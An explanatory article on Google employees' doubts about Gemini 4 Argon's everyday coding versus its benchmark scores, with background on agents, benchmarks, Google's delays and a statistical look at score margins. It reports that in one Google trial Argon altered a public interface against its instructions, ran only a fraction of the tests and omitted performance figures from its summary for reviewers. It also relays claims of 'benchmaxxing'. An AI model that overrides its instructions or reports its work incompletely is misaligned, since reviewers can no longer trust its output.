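# Google employees' doubts about Gemini 4 Argon's coding, and the gap between benchmark scores and everyday programming

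## What Gemini 4 Argon is and why its coding ability mattered to Google

Gemini 4 Argon is an AI model that Google announced on 30 September 2026, with leading scores on several programming tests. Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees found the model weaker at real programming work than those scores suggest. Google stood by the model, according to *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026).

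### How coding agents and coding benchmarks work

A language model on its own produces text. A programmer can paste in faulty code and get back a corrected version, but then has to copy it into the right file and check whether it runs. A coding agent is a model that does this work itself, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. It depends on a harness, the conventional software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits.

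If an online shop charges the wrong tax on discounted goods, a developer can describe the fault to the agent in a sentence or two. The harness passes the description to the model with a list of actions the model may request, such as searching the files, changing some lines or running a command. The model might first request a search for the word "discount". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. Through further requests, the model opens a file, rewrites the tax calculation, runs the program, gets an error message and tries again. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known products of this kind. Google's harness is Antigravity, which according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* is now used across the company's search engine, Gemini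 app, cloud business and developer tools.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A typical coding benchmark starts from a repository, the folder that holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. Its builders freeze a copy of the repository, describe a fault to repair or a feature to add, and prepare automatic tests, which are short programs that run the finished code and compare its output with the right answer. Some tests fail on the frozen copy and pass only after a successful change. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches changes that break something else. The model, inside its harness, gets a fresh copy of the repository and the description, but usually not the tests. When it stops, a scoring program runs the tests on the edited code. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, and there is normally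 no partial credit for a close attempt.

The pass rate is the number of solved tasks divided by the total, so a model that solves 156 of 200 tasks scores 78%. The score depends on the harness as well as the model, since a longer time limit or a better search tool can raise the same model's score. It also covers only what the tests check. In the shop's case, the tests would compare tax amounts, so a repair that gets every amount right would pass even if no colleague could follow the code.

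### From announcement to general release

Google's announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes the model as "our frontier model for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". A frontier model is one of the most capable that exist at a given time. Google listed real-world coding first, so the employees were doubting an ability that the company was advertising prominently.

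Google built Argon for long, multi-step agent jobs (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). The company raised the limit on a single response from 64,000 tokens to 1 million (a token is a word or part of one). Thousands of Google employees were already using the model, and some teams had given its agents large engineering jobs. On libgav1, Google's open-source video decoder, agents rewrote 32,000 lines of speed-critical code in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors. The new version ran 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version and produced identical video. Other agents were converting more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. These examples come from Google, and the Zircon conversion had not reached production because it was still going through audits, emulation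 testing and review (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). The decoder job also had an exact test of success, identical video at higher speed, which makes it closer to a benchmark task than to most daily programming.

At first, Google limited outside access to the model to members of the Fairwind Program, its scheme for vetted cybersecurity defenders. Google had opened the program on 3 September with a smaller model, and by the end of the month, Riley reports, more than 650 organisations had joined, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Program members and Google's internal teams received a version without the guardrails that limit help with hacking. Paying developers and subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan were due to get access next. Google gave safety reasons for the delay: it was still adjusting the guardrails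 in response to early testers' feedback, and it was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. Zorz gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both rates due to double later.

Google released the model generally on 13 October with a second post, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which offered it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. In the thirteen days between the two posts, most outside programmers could not check Google's scores or the employees' complaints. The programmer Simon Willison has noted that Google has since added models named Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon to the Gemini 4 family.

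### Why coding was the sore point

People had come to judge AI companies by their coding agents. Big Technology's *Does Google Have a Claude Code Counterpunch?* (May 2026) dates this shift to late 2025 and calls Claude Code and Codex "company-defining products"; Google had not had similar success. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Anthropic used the technology under Claude Code to build Cowork, an agent that organises files and drafts documents for people who never write code. A company with a weak coding agent was therefore likely to be late with general office agents too.

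Google also wanted a model that coded well for its own use. According to Android Authority, its chief financial officer said in February that the company used AI for about half of its code, while the head of Claude Code said Anthropic used it for nearly all of its own. Google later gave a figure of 75%. These shares measure how much a company uses the tools and are weak evidence of how good the tools are. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was meanwhile steering resources towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI improves without human intervention. Because AI models are software, models that program poorly can do little to improve themselves.

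Public reporting on Google's lag in AI coding goes back at least to April. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described leaders worried about falling behind while Anthropic and others sold businesses more effective and more popular coding tools. Concern was growing especially at DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, and Google was working to bring together some of its separate coding projects.

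Employees explained the lag in different ways. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google put protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat ahead of coding. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reports a similar account from a DeepMind employee who had worked on model training. Others blamed the company's structure. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were each building coding tools for developers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, a summary of a Bloomberg report of 16 July, and some engineers held that people should still write important code. Early on, Google had restricted its staff from using Gemini to write or analyse code, for fear that proprietary code would leak into training data. 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期* adds that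 the company later relaxed the rule but had by then lost many chances to experiment. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) relays an account that limited computing power and disagreement among Gemini's several leaders left coding short of resources.

All of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. Their accounts are compatible, though, because a company that gives coding low priority will also tend to leave the work to scattered teams with too few chips.

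### The model that never came out

The effects of the lag showed in the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google sells its small, fast, cheap models as Flash and its large, most capable ones as Pro. It unveiled 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. By 10 August, Nolan had counted three missed deadlines.

Bloomberg reported in July, drawing on ten current and former employees, that the model was late because its coding had fallen short of Google's internal goals. Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its programming, but one person told Bloomberg that the results were disappointing. The report described the model as "months" behind schedule. It was then a little over two weeks later than Google had publicly promised, so "months" must refer to internal plans or to the common expectation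 of a May launch. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 3% of its market value on the news.

Two sources told Cai at Reuters that Google had delayed the flagship by two months after internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan at Fortune that the company's failure to prioritise coding had caused the delays. Business Insider, as cited in The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, reported several postponements of the flagship and tied one of them to coding performance, so coding may not explain every delay.

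Google at first avoided the subject of coding. A spokesperson said in July that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and was testing the Pro model and others with partners. In response to the Axios report on morale, Google disputed that low morale had led to shortfalls in its models. It said that fewer of its AI specialists had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people to whom it offered AI jobs accepted. Those figures concern hiring and retention and do not address the claim about coding. In August, a spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and in agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself, and said that its teams were focused on this.

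At that point, the problem was visible in both benchmarks and experience. Micah Hill-Smith, who heads the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's models significantly lagged rivals on tests of coding agents. The complaint about Argon seven weeks later was different because by then the scores were good.

### New leadership at DeepMind

On 5 August Google changed DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu also took charge of Gemini 4, according to The Next Web, which cites CNBC. Gemini's two technical co-leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left the same day to found a company.

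Cai, who interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, connects the reorganisation with an effort that went beyond coding, to regain the lead in AI models and make more money from them. Five of those people said that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, so he was in charge of Gemini while its coding fell short. He had begun to address the problem before his promotion. The July reports describe him as working to unite Google's internal coding tools, and they mention a new DeepMind team, led by the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, that works only on coding. The August promotion gave Kavukcuoglu more authority, and one source told Cai that leaders in Google's cloud division expected it to ease their disputes with DeepMind over the company's limited supply of AI chips.

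The new arrangement did not get Gemini 3.5 Pro released. On 3 September Google's website still listed it as "coming soon", according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Shao also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on Flash. Google had released four Flash models since May. These models take less computing power to modify, so several teams could try out changes in parallel. Google eventually abandoned 3.5 Pro because it had missed internal goals, according to a Bloomberg report of 30 September cited by 鲍 in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*. In the same report, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst estimated that a single training run for a frontier model can cost up to $400 million in computing alone. Google's last Pro model came out in February, so Argon was its first new flagship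 in seven months.

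## What the employees said and how Google answered

Julia Love and Davey Alba of Bloomberg reported that some Google employees doubted Gemini 4 Argon's coding ability, while others thought the model had caught up with the best. Google rejected the doubts. The employees spoke anonymously, so the credibility of each claim depends largely on how many people made it and what they were in a position to know.

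### What the sceptics told Bloomberg

凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026) reports that an unspecified number of people with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did well on widely used benchmarks but less well when employees used it for their jobs. They said it struggled with some programming work. *Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model* (Wright, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's phrase, "certain coding tasks". The complaint is limited to some tasks, so Argon could still be good at most programming.

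The most specific complaint came from one person, who said the model was weak at front-end design, the part of programming that decides how an app or website looks and responds to its user. This may help explain how colleagues could honestly disagree about the same model. Someone who asks Argon for a web page sees a clumsy layout at once, while an engineer who uses it to speed up a video decoder may never ask it to design anything.

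Two people familiar with Gemini 4 told Bloomberg that it seemed to suffer from benchmaxxing, which means working to raise benchmark scores at the expense of a model's usefulness in practice. This claim about causes needs more support than a complaint about results. Anyone who uses Argon every day can notice that it disappoints, but only someone who knows something about its training could know that engineers tuned it for tests. People "familiar with" a model may have that knowledge, or they may only have used the model. Love and Alba also quoted an outside critic, Edwin Chen of the startup Surge AI, but he was criticizing the practice in general.

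Insiders also described Argon as very large. A larger model usually needs more computing power for each response, and 鲍 connects this with pressure on Google's profit margins at a time of heavy capital spending. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) also mentions the worry that Argon may be costly to run. Running costs matter more for coding agents than for chat, because an agent calls the model repeatedly during a single job. Google's low introductory price is weak evidence of those costs, since a company can accept thin margins or losses on a launch offer.

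Some employees also thought that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini, and that Gemini 4 would trail those models in some areas even at its best.

### Insiders who thought Google had caught up

Other employees told Bloomberg that the version about to launch had caught up with the leading labs. One Google employee familiar with the model's development said there was a broad consensus inside the company that Gemini 4 was at the frontier. This person said Google had tested its models rigorously and denied that they performed poorly on messy, real-world programming.

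Another person praised Argon's work with video, such as extracting metadata (descriptive information about a recording), and considered it competitive in safety and cybersecurity. Google also said publicly that Argon had beaten Astra on a test of security skills, according to Bloomberg, although Wright read the launch post as putting the two models level.

Most of these opinions can be true together. A model can be at the frontier overall and still design poor web pages. The employees who worried about the pace of progress were not contradicting those who thought Google had caught up, because a model can match its rivals in September and fall behind by December if they improve faster. The accounts conflict directly on only two points. Some insiders said Argon does badly on ordinary, untidy programming, which the employee close to its development denied. The accounts also differ on whether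 Argon still trails Fable and Astra in important areas.

### Google's reply

Google told Bloomberg that it was inaccurate to say Gemini 4 underperformed in coding and other areas. It pointed to remarks that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, had made a week earlier at the AI Agenda Live Summit, a conference held by a technology news site. Kavukcuoglu said he was encouraged by the model's performance, had complete confidence in his team, and thought Google was certainly at the frontier. He also said at the summit that Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*.

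In response to Bloomberg's questions, Google also said that its AI products had kept growing since the last Pro model came out in February. It named the business version of Gemini, the Gemini app and AI Mode in Google Search, and said the app and AI Mode each had more than a billion users.

Google's launch post, also by Kavukcuoglu, described "thousands of Googlers highlighting the model's strengths in specialized coding tasks", as well as in research and writing. Wright quotes this passage. Google's main example of finished work was Argon's faster version of the libgav1 video decoder.

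### One article and its many copies

Within two days, many sites had reported the employees' complaints in several languages, nearly all of them drawing on Love and Alba's reporting. The Star's *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026) is their article, republished in Malaysia on 2 October under their byline. Its summary line, "There is a spectrum of opinion inside Google," is more balanced than most headlines elsewhere. Bloomberg's partner in the Balkans ran a Serbian version, *Google se suočava sa skepticizmom zaposlenih zbog novog Geminija 4* (2026), also under their names.

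Gizmodo, 9to5Google and Fortune also covered the story, but all three relied on Bloomberg's interviews for the employees' remarks. Wright at Gizmodo credited Bloomberg and asked Google for a comment, which he had not received by the time he published. Schoon relayed the same report for 9to5Google. Beatrice Nolan wrote the summary in Oreskovic's Fortune newsletter. She had interviewed DeepMind engineers herself in August, but she cited only Bloomberg on Argon.

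Articles repeating Bloomberg's report were not always accurate. Kárník (2026), in *Únik z Googlu*, told Czech readers that the doubts came from a leak of internal "hodnocení", which can mean opinions but is also the ordinary Czech word for evaluations. Next to "leak", it suggests that someone had passed on documents with test results, whereas Bloomberg had described what people said. A leaked evaluation would be much stronger evidence, because it would contain tasks and scores that others could examine.

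### How far to trust the employees

The sceptics' great advantage was access to Argon, which Google's staff had been using on real code. On 30 September, hardly anyone outside Google and its security partners could use it. It is not certain, though, that all the critics had used the model themselves. 鲍 and Oreskovic describe them as people who had, but 凤凰网 cites "people with direct knowledge", which could include a manager passing on what a team had told them.

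Bloomberg also had a good record on this subject. Google's own spokesperson and the engineers who spoke to Fortune in August had largely supported its July report on Gemini 3.5 Pro's coding. That record makes it more likely that Love and Alba reported their sources accurately, but it is weaker evidence about Argon, which is a different model. Engineers who had watched one flagship fail might have expected the next one to fail too and noticed its mistakes more readily.

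The number of critics is unknown. The criticism of front-end design comes from one person and the claim of benchmaxxing from two, who may include the first. "Some employees" could mean a few people or many. The critics' jobs are also unknown, which matters because a web developer's opinion of Argon's front-end work deserves more weight than that of a researcher who tried it once. The sources probably had to stay anonymous. In The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article from April, current and former staff withheld their names because they weren't authorised to speak publicly, and the same presumably applied in September.

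A reporter was also likely to find sceptics, because Google's staff had been mocking its AI long before Argon, as 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes. One employee told the site that colleagues shared dozens of new anti-AI memes on an internal message board every week, and more whenever Google announced a product, updated a model or had a breakdown in Jetski, its internal AI coding tool. Some of the memes may express dislike of AI in general rather than disappointment with Gemini. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees had also told Axios in July that poor morale was contributing to delayed releases. General complaints about a new model are therefore weak evidence that it is bad, because employees in this mood would complain about a good one too. A specific complaint, such as weak front-end design, is stronger evidence, because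 an unhappy employee with no particular experience of the model would be less likely to make it.

It is unclear which version of the model the employees had used. Developers save many checkpoints, or versions of a model from different points in its training, and staff may test several before one goes on sale. The critics had certainly formed their opinions before the launch. According to 凤凰网, Alphabet's shares gave up the day's gains after Bloomberg's report, then rose about 1.7% in after-hours trading once Google had announced the model, although 鲍 says the after-hours gain shrank on the news. If 凤凰网 has the order right, Bloomberg published first, because Google's launch post is timed at 4 p.m. in New York, when regular trading ends. Some of the complaints may therefore concern a checkpoint that Google had since improved, but they may equally concern the final model, because companies don't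 usually change a flagship much in the last days before launch. The same uncertainty applies to the employees who thought Google had caught up, although Bloomberg does connect their opinion with the version about to come out.

The most serious gap in the reports is the lack of examples. To check a complaint about a coding agent, another programmer needs to know the instruction, the starting code, what the agent produced, what was wrong with it and which harness the agent ran in. An internal tool that cut off Argon's context or failed halfway through a job would make the model look worse than it was. Bloomberg's sources may have had good reason to withhold these details, since the code belonged to Google and a recognisable task could have identified them. But without the details, nobody outside the company could reproduce the failures. The reports are a good reason to test Argon on everyday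 work, especially front-end design, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it fails.

### How far to trust Google

Google knew far more about Argon than any of its critics did, because it had the internal test results, the usage records and the feedback of everyone who had tried the model. It also had the strongest motive to defend Argon, after a summer of delays and with its advertising built on "real-world coding". Yet its reply to Bloomberg used little of what it knew. Google called the criticism inaccurate without saying whether it disputed the point about front-end design, the charge of benchmaxxing or only the overall impression. It could have published results from its internal coding work, including the failures, without revealing any code.

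Kavukcuoglu's remarks cannot fill that gap. He made them a week before the article appeared, so he was not answering its claims, and he was speaking about Google's general position, not programming. He was also the executive in charge of the model. The user numbers are even less relevant. People use AI Mode because it is part of Google Search, and a billion of them can be satisfied with its answers whether or not Argon writes good code. Google had also reached those numbers before Argon came out.

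The account of the employee who described a consensus deserves the same caution as the sceptics' accounts, because this person was also anonymous and was reporting what other people thought. Someone familiar with the model's development may well have seen tests that ordinary users had not, but may also have been defending their own work or that of close colleagues. Any consensus was incomplete, since Love and Alba had found employees who disagreed.

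The praise from "thousands of Googlers" is hard to weigh against a handful of anonymous critics without knowing how many employees tried the model and how many reported problems. Praise from 3,000 employees would show that Argon was popular if 4,000 had used it, but would mean little if 40,000 had. (These numbers are invented, because only the word "thousands" is public.) The same sentence in the launch post covers coding, research and writing, so some of those employees may have praised only Argon's prose. "Specialized coding tasks" is also an odd response to complaints about everyday programming, since an employee could find Argon excellent at specialized work and still find it poor at building a web page.

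The libgav1 project is better evidence than any of these statements because it concerns work that Argon did. It shows that the model's agents can make a large and difficult change to an existing program, which a model that only did well on tests might not manage. But it is a single success that Google chose to publish. The line count and speed gain describe only the finished product, so readers cannot tell from them how many attempts failed or how much engineers had to correct. The speed gain is measured against an earlier Rust version, so it does not show how Argon's code would compare with the best that a specialist could write by hand.

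### A better-documented example from Google

Google published a more informative case on 13 October, the day of the general release. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe asking Argon to speed up the Agent Development Kit, Google's open-source software for building AI agents. The kit has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files. The three work for Google Cloud, one of them in marketing, and wrote the article to promote the model. But they included their instructions to Argon, a link to the final code and an account of what went wrong.

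In the first attempt, Argon got one paragraph of instructions and no information about how the team works. It was told to remove noticeable delays without changing the public interface, the parts of the program that other people's software relies on. Argon spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited anything, and it found real causes of delay. The version that Google shipped includes some of the code from this two-hour run. Argon also made mistakes that a colleague would have objected to. It subtly altered the public description of the program's login data, despite its instructions. It ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 automatic tests, and it left the performance figures out of its summary for reviewers.

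The team then gave Argon its written guidelines, told it to produce a change that the maintainers would approve, and turned on a setting in Antigravity that keeps the goal in view during long jobs. Argon worked unsupervised for 11 hours. It first read 12 files of guidelines, and shortly before finishing, it found a bug in its own work and reran all 16,892 tests. The engineers accepted two of the six improvements it proposed. These cut the time the program needs to prepare a long session by about 40% and made it load 21% faster.

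Both camps inside Google could find support here. Argon worked overnight without help and understood a large program well enough to find delays whose causes were far from where they appeared. It also needed a second attempt, written rules and human reviewers before the team had something to ship. Reviewers accepted two of its six proposals, but they can reject working code for being too complicated or bringing too little benefit, so this is not a success rate for Argon's coding. An engineer still had to read and judge all six proposals, work that an employee using the model every day would notice and that a 40% gain does not measure.

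Like the libgav1 project, this job had a goal that a computer can measure. Neither job required Argon to design anything a user would see, so neither is evidence about the one weakness that Bloomberg's sources described precisely.

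## How Google's own coding scores were produced

Google's main public evidence for Argon's coding ability was a set of benchmark scores. Google published the first scores with the announcement on 30 September. On 13 October, the day of the general release, it published a table of 19 tests, four of which measure coding. Argon led narrowly on two of the four and trailed by about ten points on the other two (Actu Alt Plus, *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark*, 2026).

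| Coding test | Argon | Best rival in the table | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9% | 74.2% | +3.7 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 91.9% | 90.3% | +1.6 |
| FrontierSWE | 55.0% | 65.5% | −10.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.4% | 66.4% | −9.0 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the best rival on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best on FrontierSWE.

### DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming jobs

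Google said in September that Argon had set a record in real-world software engineering, 凤凰网 reported. The claim was evidently based on DeepSWE v1.1, on which Google reported scores of 77.9% for Argon, 74.2% for Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for Astra.

The company Datacurve built DeepSWE to test coding agents on long jobs in real programs. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* describes 113 tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The tasks come from 91 open-source repositories, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Most repositories therefore supply only one task, so a model can't get a high score just by knowing a few popular projects well.

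Many coding benchmarks reuse changes that a project's developers have already published, so a model may have been trained on them or may find them online during the test. Datacurve commissions new tasks instead, as its engineer James Shi explained in a talk at AI Engineer's 2026 conference. It doesn't submit the solutions to the projects, and the agents have no internet access while they work.

In one task, the agent extends the programming language ABS. Users could already select part of a list by giving a start and an end, and the agent has to add a third number, the step, which lets them take every second item, for example. The prompt is brief, so the agent has to find the right place in the code and choose among many acceptable solutions. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the benchmark's solutions need, on average, about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench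 Pro, an earlier benchmark. In another example, from Datacurve's front page, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, the agent adds configuration files to Cliffy, a toolkit for command-line programs, along with rules for which setting wins when two conflict. Neither task involves front-end design.

When the agent finishes, a grading program applies its changes to a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there. People wrote these tests by hand to check what the program does, so any solution with the right behaviour passes, regardless of how its code is structured or named. An agent fails the task if it runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text it can process. If the service that hosts the model breaks down, the attempt doesn't count.

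Datacurve introduced the fresh copy with version 1.1 in June. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve also fixed tasks whose supporting software had changed over time and removed tests that could pass or fail at random. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

For its public leaderboard, Datacurve runs every model in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. SWE-bench uses the same harness for one of its leaderboards to compare models directly, without special tools that might favour one of them. A developer at Google would more likely use Argon through Antigravity or the internal tool Jetski. Those products have more features, which can help or hinder a model, so a DeepSWE score is a better guide to the model than to the product an employee uses.

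### Where the three DeepSWE figures came from

Google ran the Argon test itself, using mini-SWE-agent and the highest thinking level, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a catalogue of published scores that cites Google's method page. The thinking level sets how much a model reasons before it acts. Argon's highest level is called "high", according to Artificial Analysis.

The effort setting can change a score by more than the gap between Argon and its rivals. When Anthropic tested one of its models on DeepSWE in July, the pass rate rose from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at maximum effort. Argon may be more or less sensitive to the setting, but an employee who chose a lower level to save time or money was getting weaker coding performance than Google's table shows.

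Astra's 74.1% matches the figure on Datacurve's leaderboard, so Google very likely took it from there. Datacurve had run Astra through all 113 tasks four times in mini-SWE-agent, at a setting called Extra High, and averaged the results. Argon and Astra can therefore be compared fairly directly, since both were given the same tasks and harness, each at a high setting. The main difference is that an outside company tested Astra, while Google tested its own model and could choose which version to test.

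The 74.2% figure for Opus 5.5 probably came from Anthropic. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, a note on how it tested an earlier model, Google DeepMind said that it took rivals' scores from their makers unless it stated otherwise. The arithmetic also suggests Anthropic as the source, because Anthropic has averaged five runs in its DeepSWE tests of other models. Five complete runs of the 113 tasks can produce 74.2%, with 419 successes in 565 attempts, but neither one run nor four can. In a single run, solving 84 tasks gives 74.3% and solving 83 gives 73.5%. This is only a clue, because discarding a few attempts would change the arithmetic.

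If Anthropic did supply the figure, Opus 5.5 may have run in a different harness from Argon. Anthropic doesn't always name its harness. For Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.3% in November, it referred only to its standard configuration.

Argon's 77.9% corresponds to 88 solved tasks out of 113. That score could come from a single run or an average of several. Google said in its note on the earlier model that it averaged multiple trials on smaller benchmarks, and it may have done the same here.

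Datacurve tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's small models, in September and got 73.8%. That result gives some outside support to Google's number, because if a small model can score that well, 77.9% for the flagship is easy to believe. It also makes the flagship look less impressive, because the flagship beat Google's own budget model by only 4.1 points on the test Google had used to claim a record.

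### How much a lead of 3.7 points means

Datacurve could have written 113 other tasks of the same kind. Argon would then have solved a few more or a few fewer, by luck alone. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For a model with a true pass rate *p*, tested once on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At a true pass rate of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points with 100 tasks, 4.1 with DeepSWE's 113, and 1.9 with 500. A score falls within one standard error of the true rate about two times in three, and within two about 95% of the time. So a model that would solve 75% of all such tasks could easily score 71% or 79% on DeepSWE.

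Datacurve's first leaderboard gave margins of this size, listing one model at 56% plus or minus 5 points and another at 10% plus or minus 3. Those margins almost exactly match the formula's result for one standard error, so 95% confidence margins would be about twice as wide.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because chance can raise one and lower the other. Suppose Argon and Opus 5.5 had each taken a separate set of 113 tasks. The standard error is 3.9 points for Argon's score and 4.1 for Opus 5.5's. The standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.7 points. Argon's lead of 3.7 points is about two-thirds of that, and two equally good models would differ by 3.7 points or more about half the time. The 95% range for the true difference would run from Argon trailing by 7 points to Argon leading by 15. To separate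 the models with that confidence, Datacurve would have needed about 1,000 tasks in each set.

But both models took the same 113 tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. If Datacurve happened to write an unusually hard set, both scores would fall, and much of that bad luck would cancel out in the difference. A task that both models solve, or both fail, gives no help in deciding which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree do. If Argon alone solves *b* tasks and Opus 5.5 alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference is

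√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

Argon's lead amounts to about four tasks. Google's table gives only the totals, so the splits used here are invented. If Argon solved 12 tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, and failed 8 that Opus 5.5 solved, the standard error of the lead would be 3.9 points instead of 5.7. If those counts were 6 and 2, it would be 2.5 points. The more often the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks, the stronger the evidence a small lead provides of a real difference.

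Models probably succeed and fail on many of the same DeepSWE tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* describes a statistical model that gives each AI system one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The lab fitted it to most of 36,289 recorded results and tested it on the rest. Given one success and one failure at random, the statistical model gave the success a higher probability about 84% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from the gap between strong and weak systems, but it also suggests that a task that is hard for one system tends to be hard for others.

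A lead of four tasks would be weak evidence if each model had made only one attempt per task. In the best case for Google, Argon solved every task that Opus 5.5 solved and four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be as likely to favour one model as the other, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20.

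An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so averaging repeated runs gives a more reliable score. Averaging can't remove the luck in which tasks Datacurve chose to write. With results for each task from several runs of both models, a statistician might find that Argon's lead is real. The Stanford lab has released such results for 68 systems, and anyone with the same data for Argon could do this analysis. From the totals alone, Argon is somewhat more likely to be better than Opus 5.5 at these tasks than worse, and the same goes for Astra.

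Larger gaps on DeepSWE are much more informative. Google's previous Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 10% on the first version of the test. Luck in the choice of tasks can't explain the rise to 78%, and the changes in version 1.1 were too small to account for it. The score is therefore good evidence that Google had caught up with the leading models on this kind of task, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain carries over to other programming.

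### Apps, day-long projects and the command line

Vibe Code Bench tests whether a model can build an application from a description in ordinary language. Of the four coding tests, it is the closest to the work that Bloomberg's source criticised, because the result is something a person can use. Argon scored 91.9%, but that doesn't settle the complaint, because an app can do everything its description requires and still look clumsy.

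Argon led this test by 1.6 points. If each task is scored as a pass or a failure, and each model gets different tasks, it would take about 2,400 tasks per model to distinguish that gap from luck with 95% confidence. Using the same tasks for both would reduce that number. The scores are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

FrontierSWE gives an agent much larger jobs. The current version has 34 tasks, and an agent may spend up to 20 hours on each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. In one task the agent rewrites Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. In another it trains a model to forecast the weather, and in a third it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity. Each model attempts every task five times, and each attempt earns a score from 0 to 100%, so partial success counts.

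Argon scored 55.0% against Astra's 65.5%, a notable weakness in a model that Google built for long jobs and whose best-known successes, the video decoder and the overnight work on the Agent Development Kit, were also long jobs. But the test has only 34 tasks. Because it allows partial credit, the formula for pass rates gives only an upper limit on the standard error. For the difference between the two models, that limit is about 12 points, before any reduction from comparing them on the same tasks. The true standard error is probably much smaller, but Argon's deficit on this test needs the same caution as its lead on DeepSWE.

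A group led by Stanford and the Laude Institute released the first Terminal-Bench in 2025. Its tasks take place on the command line, where a programmer types instructions instead of clicking. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks. Its makers removed 8 tasks from the previous version and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Some of the old tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, the makers also adjusted the time, memory and processing power for each task so that fewer agents would fail for lack of resources. The score is the share of tasks that a given combination of agent and model completes.

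On 13 October, Google reported scores of 57.4% for Argon and 66.4% for Opus 5.5. The test has 66 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, ignoring the overlap in tasks, and the nine-point gap is slightly larger than one standard error. A later table on Google DeepMind's website, which uses results from Artificial Analysis, shows a smaller gap, with Argon at 57.1% and Opus 5.5 at 59.6%. Nearly all of the change comes from Opus 5.5, whose score is almost seven points lower. The most likely reason is a difference in harness or settings, since both tables name the same version of the test. If a change of tester can move a score by almost seven points, a lead of 3.7 points on DeepSWE could also come from the set-up, particularly if Google and Anthropic each tested their own model.

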